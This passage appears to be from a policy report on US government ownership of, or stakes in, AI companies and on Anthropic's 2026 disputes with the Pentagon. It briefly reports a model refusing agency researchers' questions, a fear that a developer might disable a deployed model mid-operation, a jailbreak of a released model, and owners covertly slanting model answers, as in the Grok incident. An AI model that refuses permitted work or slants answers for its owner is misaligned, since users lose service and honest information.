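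Whoever held both shares would control Anthropic. Porcaro thinks a court would award some compensation for them, since control is worth a lot, but the award might be far less than the value of the company. The other shareholders would still own their shares, and the prospectus had warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests.

The argument is clever and should worry anyone who assumes the price alone makes a takeover impossible. But the other shareholders agreed to let Anthropic's founders and trustees control the company, not the government. If the rest of the stock fell by a fifth after the seizure, they would lose more than $300 billion and would certainly sue. Porcaro himself expects lawsuits and departing engineers, and thinks judges might be skeptical of such a novel approach. The government would still need legal authority for the seizure, as Truman did, however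 little it paid.

### What the money might not buy

A purchase would transfer the weights, patents and contracts, but the staff could leave, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor. The purchase would also make many of them rich enough to do so. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, a holding worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If the government bought them out in cash, they could use the money to start a competitor. A private buyer would normally try to keep them by offering shares they receive only if they stay, but a fully state-owned company couldn't offer shares in the same form.

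Much of the computing power also belongs to others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that Anthropic relies more on rented cloud capacity, while OpenAI more often buys its own chips and servers. If the government took over Anthropic, it would therefore depend on cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because those companies are in the business of renting out computers. The Defense Production Act is well suited to putting the government's orders for computing first.

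Google and Meta would be harder to take over. Their AI laboratories have no shares of their own, so the government would have to buy the whole parent company or separate the laboratory from it. Alphabet, Google's parent, first reached a value of $4 trillion in January 2026, more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Taking only the laboratory would be cheaper, but it has no market price, and an owner who loses part of a property can usually claim for damage to the rest. Google uses its models in search, advertising and office software, so that claim could be very large. If the government left Google alone, one of the strongest developers would stay privately owned.

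Foreign investors and offices would also complicate a takeover. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought shares in Anthropic in November, and Exame lists SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi among the expected investors in OpenAI's latest round. A 1953 treaty with Japan requires the United States to promptly pay just compensation for property it takes from Japanese companies, so underpaying SoftBank could cause a diplomatic dispute. The companies also employ researchers abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain can review a change of control at an AI business there on national security grounds.

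### Railways, General Motors and a market collapse

These obstacles are weaker if Congress cooperates, as it has before. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the country's railways, which could not handle the traffic of the First World War. He relied on a 1916 law that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. In Jackson's terms, he had the full support of Congress, which Truman lacked.

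Wilson also avoided paying to buy the railways. The owners kept their shares, and the government paid them rent based on the railways' average operating income over the previous three years. It returned the railways in March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion on them. A government could rent an AI company in the same way, but rent based on average past profits would come to little or nothing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.38 billion to $16.96 billion in a single year, and the company still made an operating loss. Shareholders who had paid for future growth would reject those terms. Congress could write another formula, but the courts would have the final say on whether it was fair.

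The government's purchase of General Motors is a precedent for buying a company that has failed. General Motors filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009. The US Treasury put in about $50 billion in total and received 61 percent of the new company that emerged. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013 and lost about $11 billion. The government did not have to seize the company, because General Motors needed the money and no private lender would provide it. Anthropic has just raised $119.5 billion, so it could refuse a similar offer.

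That may change. Anthropic's commitments up to 2030 average more than $100 billion a year, while its current annualized sales are about $81 billion. OpenAI's sales were flat through October and November, and it has struggled to raise money at a reduced price. If both companies lost 80 percent of their value, the government could buy them for about $580 billion, or 8 percent of its annual spending. Schneier and Sanders's plan for national laboratories depends on a similar fall in value.

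A government willing to wait would do better to buy after a bankruptcy than just before one. Anthropic's computing contracts would not shrink if its share price fell, and they currently exceed the $580 billion that both companies would then cost. A bankruptcy court can let a company drop such contracts, as General Motors did with many of its dealers, and leave its suppliers to claim whatever money remains.

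A collapse would make a takeover affordable, but people who support public control on safety grounds mostly fear a company that is close to building something extremely powerful. Investors would probably have noticed too, and the price would be higher than it is now. The government could still act quickly if Congress had already passed a law setting the conditions for a takeover and a method of valuation. Such a law would need 60 votes in the Senate, and Anthropic's admission to the Nasdaq 100 on December 21 will put its shares into the retirement savings of many more American voters.

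## Proposals for a public stake in AI companies

Buying Anthropic and OpenAI outright would cost about $2.9 trillion, but a government could instead ask for some of their shares or take shares through a tax. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half of every large AI company. OpenAI discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, and President Trump said a partnership with the companies would be "a beautiful thing". Critics on the left and the right replied that a government with shares in the companies it regulates would have a reason to regulate them less strictly.

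### Sanders's plan to take half

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on AI companies, payable in stock. Each company would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund held half of the total. A company with a billion shares worth $1,000 each would issue another billion and receive nothing for them, so each old share would be worth about $500. Shareholders would probably argue that this is a taking of property that requires compensation, even if Congress called it a tax.

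The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, AI chips, advanced robots or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies that also do other business would have to split off the AI part within 90 days. That is very fast for a company like Google. AT&T took almost two years to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to do so.

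Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI were together worth only about $0.9 trillion at their June valuations, so most of the fund's value would have to come from other companies, presumably including Nvidia.

Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to one party. They could not own shares in AI companies, and would have to wait five years after leaving before working for one. But the same party often controls both houses of Congress, as Democrats will from January, and its leaders would then write every list. The Supreme Court has also been weakening limits on the president's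 power to dismiss officials, so the commissioners' protection against dismissal might be weaker than it looks.

The fund would elect as many directors to each company's board as its shares allowed. These directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a shareholder resolution but would need another shareholder's votes to pass one.

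One clause would severely limit what the fund could do for safety. It would bar the commissioners from voting in ways that coordinate the "competitive conduct" of rival companies. This is a sensible protection against a cartel, but it would probably also stop them from making OpenAI and Anthropic pause at the same time. Common ownership would therefore not end the race between the companies, even though ending it is one of the better reasons for common ownership.

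Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's market value on payments to the public and on services such as health care. For a $7 trillion fund, this comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. It isn't clear where the cash would come from. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to pay for this, and OpenAI, which spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in early 2026, cannot afford to pay dividends.

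Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money even if the AI bubble burst (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). He is right that the government could not lose its investment, since it would pay nothing for the shares. But the annual payments would still shrink, and people who had come to rely on them would feel that as a loss.

### OpenAI's 5 percent and Trump's partnership

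OpenAI has proposed a much smaller stake of 5 percent, which would be worth about $62 billion at its December valuation of $1.25 trillion. Altman first suggested donating shares to the government in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*, which relays a CNBC report. The shares would help start his proposed public fund, which would invest in a range of long-term assets. In July 2026, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* described the talks with the administration as early and linked them to rising political pressure on the company. Altman wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to give up 5 percent too, but Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*.

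Trump has been enthusiastic but vague about a public stake in AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said on June 5 (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Vice President JD Vance later said that Trump supported a public stake but preferred "pre-distribution" (giving people a share of the wealth at the start) to handing out cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*). Around the beginning of October, Trump told *Time* magazine that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

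| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's idea | Trump's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | 50 percent of each large AI company | 5 percent of OpenAI and, Altman hopes, of its rivals | Not specified |
| How the government gets it | A tax paid in new shares | A donation | Probably a deal with each company |
| Votes and board seats | Both | Not settled | Not specified |
| Position in December 2026 | Not passed; lapses in January | Talks reported, no deal announced | No formal offer |

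Sanders's bill went to committee on the day he introduced it (BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026)). In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The Democratic majority will be friendlier, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill and win 60 votes in the Senate. A small donated stake is more likely, although OpenAI has less reason to offer one if it no longer expects anything worse.

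### Why an owner might weaken the rules

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders share Senator Bernie Sanders's worry about the power of AI billionaires, but they think a public stake could make the problem worse. They argue in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that a government that owned shares would gain whenever the companies became more valuable, so it would have reason to relax safety rules, tolerate the mistreatment of workers and hold back competitors. If the fund owned part of Nvidia, for example, its managers would be as eager as any private investor for the company to sell chips at home and abroad.

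They also think this explains why AI executives like the idea, since the executives expect to gain more from favorable policy than they give up in shares. Nobody outside the companies can verify that motive, but it would make business sense. OpenAI could recover the cost of giving up a 5 percent stake if friendlier rules raised the value of the remaining 95 percent by a little over 5 percent.

Free-market critics predict nearly the opposite. American Action Forum's *An end to AI competition* argues that government directors would create perverse incentives that slow innovation and deprive customers of new products. Sanders's bill could produce either result, because its instructions to directors favor caution but its annual payments depend on a high share price.

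Suppose a public fund owns half of a $1 trillion AI company, and a regulator is considering a safety delay that would cut the company's value by 10 percent, or $100 billion. The fund would lose $50 billion, which might create a strong temptation to forgo the delay.

But the government already has an interest in the company's profits, because it takes 21 percent of them in corporate tax. Shareholders value a company by what it will earn after tax. If the delay costs them $100 billion, it must reduce profits before tax by about $127 billion, since

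*127 × (1 − 0.21) ≈ 100*.

The Treasury would lose the other $27 billion.

| Public stake | Loss on the shares | Lost tax | Total public loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $27 billion | $27 billion |
| 5 percent | $5 billion | $27 billion | $32 billion |
| 50 percent | $50 billion | $27 billion | $77 billion |

So the government has a conflict of interest even without public ownership. A 5 percent stake would increase its financial interest by about a fifth, and a 50 percent stake would nearly triple it. These figures assume the company pays the full tax rate on all its profits. AI companies that are losing money may pay little tax for years, so a stake would probably increase the government's interest by more than the table shows.

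An ideal regulator would compare the whole $127 billion loss with the harm that the delay might prevent, and would reach the same decision whether pension funds or the Treasury owned the shares. The objection therefore depends on officials caring more about the government's money than about other people's. Most probably do, especially when voters can see the loss. Missing tax revenue is hard to notice, but a fall in the share price is visible the same day. Under Sanders's formula, a 10 percent fall across the whole fund would cut everyone's $1,000 by about $100. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund, and its size was a leading issue in the state's 2018 election for governor.

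### Taxes as an alternative

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather tax the companies. They mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax the energy that data centers use, and a similar tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process. They would add regulation and a public option like Switzerland's to influence how the companies behave.

Bernie Sanders has a good reason to prefer shares to an ordinary profits tax. In a June speech quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, he called the stock "far more valuable" than the profits, and a company that makes no profit would owe no profits tax. A tax on energy or tokens would avoid this problem because the company would owe it even while losing money.

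But such taxes would not remove the conflict of interest. A government that taxed tokens would earn more when people used AI more, whether or not they used it safely. American states had this problem with tobacco. In a 1998 settlement, the largest cigarette companies promised to pay the states billions of dollars a year. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might go bankrupt. More than 30 state attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond, because a bankruptcy could have interrupted the settlement payments. This conflict did not depend on the states owning shares. The money did not make the states generally lenient, though, as they also kept raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking in public places.

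A tax has one clear advantage over a stake in a single company. If every AI company pays the same rate, the government has little reason to favor any of them, whereas a government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would want OpenAI to do better. Sanders's plan avoids most of this favoritism by taking a 50 percent stake in every large AI company, though the fund would still lose money if a new competitor took their customers before its own sales reached $200 million.

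### What Norway's oil wealth shows

Schneier and Nathan Sanders use Norway as their main example. They write that its wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener, and that the government's dependence on those companies has held back climate policy.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2.3 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*, but it is a poor test of what a controlling owner could do. It invests only outside Norway and generally may not hold more than 10 percent of a company's voting shares, so it has never been able to control Shell or ExxonMobil. It has sometimes voted against their managers. In 2023 it supported shareholder proposals for stricter emissions targets at ExxonMobil and Chevron, but most other shareholders voted against the proposals.

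The Norwegian state owns 67 percent of Equinor, the country's largest oil company, and taxes oil profits at 78 percent. The tax brings in far more than Equinor's dividends. If oil money has made Norwegian governments reluctant to limit drilling, taxation is at least as much a cause as ownership. This is a problem for proposals to avoid such a conflict of interest by taxing companies instead of owning shares in them.

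Norway's climate record is mixed. It began taxing carbon emissions from offshore oil production in 1991, when the state owned all of Statoil, now called Equinor. In 1996, partly to avoid the tax, Statoil started burying about a million tons of carbon dioxide a year under the North Sea. But most of the emissions from Norwegian oil come from burning it, usually abroad, and Norway has kept issuing licenses to look for more. The state was willing to make its company cleaner but not much smaller. A government that owned half of OpenAI might similarly accept safety tests but resist a long pause.

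Norway did better at preventing accidents, which is closer to AI safety than climate policy is. In 2004 it moved offshore safety from the agency that managed its oil resources to a separate regulator. That November, gas burst from the seabed beneath Statoil's Snorre A platform. Nobody died, but the new regulator found 28 rule breaches, and Statoil paid a fine of 80 million kroner. The state still owned more than 70 percent of the company, so it bore most of the cost of the fine. The amount was small for Statoil, but the regulator had not protected the company from embarrassment.

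Norway's fund provides better evidence for the objection, though from a different industry. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended the ethical rules under which the fund excludes companies, pending a review. The finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the biggest American technology companies. Those shares had become such a large part of the fund's value that applying the rules to them could be costly.

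A broader American comparison also supports Schneier and Nathan Sanders. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants and water utilities under federal clean-air and drinking-water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalized. Most belonged to local governments and had no share price to protect, so the reason was probably political influence or a reluctance to raise customers' bills. Still, the study suggests that Norway's treatment of Statoil may be unusual.

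### What Washington has done with its shares

The US government has already become a shareholder on a large scale. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported that the government had stakes in 41 companies by December 2026, using a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. The number is somewhat misleading, because the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* shows that 22 of the deals had only been announced, while 15 had closed and four had partly closed.

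The US government's stake in Intel is by far its largest. It got about 10 percent of the company in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, of which $5.7 billion was grant money that Intel had already won but not yet received, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The government has no seat on Intel's board. Artvoice valued the stake at $67 billion in July 2026, which would be a large gain for taxpayers if the government could sell at that price. So far, little public evidence shows that the government has changed a rule to help Intel. But any future decision on chip tariffs or subsidies will affect the value of the government's shares, so Intel's competitors have good reason to watch for favoritism.

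The government has used its golden share in U.S. Steel more openly. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the roughly 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, and the company gave in. This case supports Bernie Sanders in one respect, since the government used its power for something other than profit. A golden share pays no dividend, so the government had no financial reason to side with the company. But it overrode the company's plan to protect a particular plant whose workers are also voters. A president with similar power over an AI company might use it to keep a data center open in a swing state.

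The next stake could be in Nvidia. Trump said in late November that it was "probably not too late" to take one, and White House officials told Semafor he was serious, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia doesn't need the government's help.

Nvidia would be the hardest case yet, because Washington decides which chips it may sell to China. The government already has a financial interest in that decision, because it has taken a share of the proceeds from approved AI chip sales to China since January 2026. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) estimates that share at 15 to 20 percent. Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, according to CBS News, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. A public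 stake would give the president another reason to approve exports that his security advisers opposed.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee but now has "a personal stake in the teams". He expects the Democratic Congress to investigate the deals in 2027. A Senate defense bill would let the Pentagon buy shares in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries until 2037, although the committee that wrote it acknowledged a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption" in such work.

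### How to reduce the conflict

Supporters of a public stake have suggested several ways to limit the conflict. The simplest is for the government to hold non-voting shares. This would stop politicians from using votes to save a favorite plant or appoint a friend to the board. But the government would still have a financial incentive to weaken rules, because non-voting shares gain as much as voting shares when a regulator approves a risky model. It would also lack the power that Bernie Sanders wants a public stake to provide.

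An independent fund would help more, especially if it sold most of its AI shares and bought a wide range of other investments. OpenAI has proposed something similar. If AI companies made up 5 percent of a fund, a 10 percent fall in their value would reduce the fund by only half a percent, too little for most people to notice in their annual payment. But a fund that sold its shares would lose the votes that came with them. Sanders's fund would have to keep its AI shares to keep control, so its money would remain concentrated in the companies Congress was regulating.

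The government could also keep the regulator separate from the fund. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had to promote nuclear power while judging its safety, is a warning against combining them. Sanders's bill would put the fund's commission inside the Treasury, so the commission would at least not run the safety tests. The regulator would need a budget independent of the fund's returns and the power to publish its findings without approval from the president or the Treasury. Norway's experience suggests that this can work. It would be harder in the United States if the president could dismiss both the regulator and the fund's commissioners. Neither arrangement would stop Congress from weakening the law to protect the annual payments.

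Some on the left think these repairs address the wrong problem. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* accepts public ownership but argues that ownership alone doesn't give the public any control. It points out that even Trump wants the government to own part of these companies. It proposes giving decisions to the people whose lives AI changes, particularly workers whose jobs it threatens, rather than leaving them to elected officials. This answers the objection better than non-voting shares do, because someone who might lose a job to a new model has a reason to resist it even if the share price rises.

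The difficulty is deciding who should have a vote. Volkswagen has had something close to democratic ownership for decades. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20 percent of the company's votes and appoints two of the 20 members of its supervisory board, and employ​ee representatives make up another ten. Volkswagen still fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, which American regulators exposed in 2015. Board members may well have known nothing about the software, and Germany was also lenient toward carmakers that had no public shareholder. But the workers and the state government both wanted Volkswagen to sell more cars, and nobody on the board represented the people who breathed the exhaust.

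## The US government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026

A president can put pressure on an AI company even if the government owns no shares in it. Anthropic had two serious disputes with the Trump administration in 2026. In February the Pentagon told the company to drop two limits on military use and punished it for refusing. In June the government restricted access to the company's most advanced models. Opponents of nationalization see both disputes as a warning that public control means control by whoever holds office.

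### The Pentagon's demand

The fullest account of the first dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's contracts let it use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive hacking, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

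In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI (Amodei, 2026). The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved, mostly because he thought current models were too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He thought such weapons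 might one day prove critical to national defense, and he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it. The Pentagon never used the Defense Production Act, and it is doubtful that the Act allows it to make a company change its product.

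### The order of February 27

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon, a military contractor, from renting Anthropic the computers that run Claude.

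Agencies with no part in the dispute complied within days. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency all stopped using Claude or began phasing it out.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day and said it had secured the protections Anthropic wanted, along with others. Its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, identified a weakness in the contract: if the government broke these terms, OpenAI's only remedy was to end the deal. Anthropic had also assumed it was free to end its contract.

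The Pentagon wrote down its reasons afterward, in a four-page memo of March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic then gave the court evidence that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not contest this. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which makes it hard to believe that he saw the company as a saboteur.

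The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Amodei also apologized for the tone of a leaked message to his staff, in which he had accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about their deal.

### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. It won in California in August and lost in September before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

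| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions count as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier must intend harm | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
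| Skipped procedures | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stands |

The difference in wording explains much of the split, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Both laws target sabotage and similar interference, but the 2018 law doesn't explicitly require an adversary to be behind it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

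The judges also read the same facts differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied on two incidents, one in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency and another in which Anthropic said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Northern District of California ruling describes both more mildly. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the military operation, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

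Each court was probably partly right about the Pentagon's motive. Anthropic would have escaped the designation if it had signed, so its refusal did cause the designation. But if the Pentagon had only wanted a different supplier, it could have stopped buying from Anthropic, as Amodei had offered to let it do. More than a week before the deadline, a senior defense official told Axios that the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price". Anger explains the severity of the punishment better than fear of sabotage does.

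The appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every AI company trains its own models, and every model sometimes refuses a request or behaves unexpectedly. Judge Neomi Rao, who was in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" during oral argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description is equally true of OpenAI's models. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions get in its way.

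On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It said in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

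In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, while the California injunction still blocks the broader measures. Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts his complaint that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These limits are much wider than the two in the court record, so he may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary terms for other customers.

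### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

While the lawsuits continued, other parts of the government were working closely with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and news reports said the NSA and NASA had begun using it. Anthropic later released a version called Fable 5 to the public.

In June the government barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company could comply only by turning both models off. According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get it to ignore its safeguards. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and didn't justify such a broad restriction.

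The government published no evidence. It could have had classified information that Chinese users had accessed the model, though The Cairo Review doubts that this was the main reason for the order. It was also unclear which official made the decision. The Commerce Department, the White House and intelligence agencies all seem to have taken part. The government partly lifted the order after about two weeks.

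Anthropic's share prospectus later described the measures as export restrictions, which suggests that officials used export-control law. That law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, which would explain why the order covered employees in California. Its use would also have left Anthropic in a weaker legal position than it had against the Pentagon, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge government agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim.

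The restriction is hard to reconcile with the executive order Trump signed the same month. He had withdrawn an earlier draft in late May, and the final version rejected any requirement for companies to get permission before releasing a model. The 30-day review it set up is voluntary and protects companies' trade secrets. But several AI executives reportedly believed that officials now expected early access regardless of the order's terms. After what happened to Fable 5, refusing that access would be risky for a company.

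### What an owner could have ordered

If the government had owned Anthropic in February, Hegseth could have told its managers to remove the two limits. He would not have needed a contract or faced a lawsuit, and the public might never have heard about it. A manager could have resigned or gone to the press, but the government could have appointed a replacement.

The demand became public because Anthropic is privately owned. Anthropic published its reasons, and the lawsuit forced the government to produce Michael's memo and his emails. About 15 groups of outsiders filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one brief was filed for the government, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

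But the refusal did little to stop the Pentagon from getting what it wanted. OpenAI signed a contract within hours, and Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. One company's refusal can alert Congress and the public to a demand, but it can't prevent a use of AI that another company is willing to support.

Companies can also capture the officials who control them. Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which American routes and what they could charge. The board came to protect the airlines it regulated, and in 40 years it let no new company join the major carriers. The economist Alfred Kahn took charge of it in 1977, concluded that he couldn't reform it, and helped persuade Congress to abolish it. An AI licensing office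 could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from new competitors in the same way. This is a much stronger argument against licenses that limit entry to a market than against safety tests that any company can pass.

### Control over what models say

Thierer also fears for free speech. He quotes Greg Lukianoff, who heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. Lukianoff warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". David Sacks, whom the essay calls Trump's AI czar, expresses a similar fear about "Central Government AI". The foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined, supported Anthropic in court.

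An owner can change what a model says without banning anything. Developers reward some answers during training and give the model standing instructions that users normally don't see. An official could use either method to make the model's answers slightly more favorable to the president or vaguer about a scandal. These changes would be harder to notice than a story dropped from a newspaper, because someone who asks an AI model a question has no earlier version of the answer to compare.

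Private owners can do this too. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly and could switch to a competitor. Switching would be harder if the government owned all the leading models.

The US government has already taken an interest in what models say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that failed them. Thierer cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and a talk-show host's jokes about Trump. The government doesn't own those broadcasters, so the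 example counts against giving officials vague powers over licenses as well as public ownership.

The law would give users of a state-owned model some protection. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so xAI may give Grok whatever opinions it likes. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the passenger railway Amtrak was part of the government under the First Amendment, in a case about a political artist whose billboard Amtrak had refused to display. So users might be able to sue a state-owned AI company that punished them for their opinions. But the artist lost when the case went back to a lower court. Governments also have wide freedom over their own speech, and a judge might decide that a public model's answers are government speech.

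Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, shows the limits of legal protection. The law forbids officials to interfere with its journalism. But in March 2025 Trump ordered cuts to its parent agency, and managers put more than 1,300 Voice of America staff on leave. Its journalists sued and won some early rulings, but most of its programs had already gone off the air. A similar law for a public AI laboratory might stop officials from editing its AI's answers, but it would not stop them from closing the team responsible for those answers.

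The speech objection is therefore a serious argument against full government ownership, and against any license that depends on the opinions in a model's output. It has little force against a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, provided the law limits the examiners to that question.

### Whether officials can judge a frontier model

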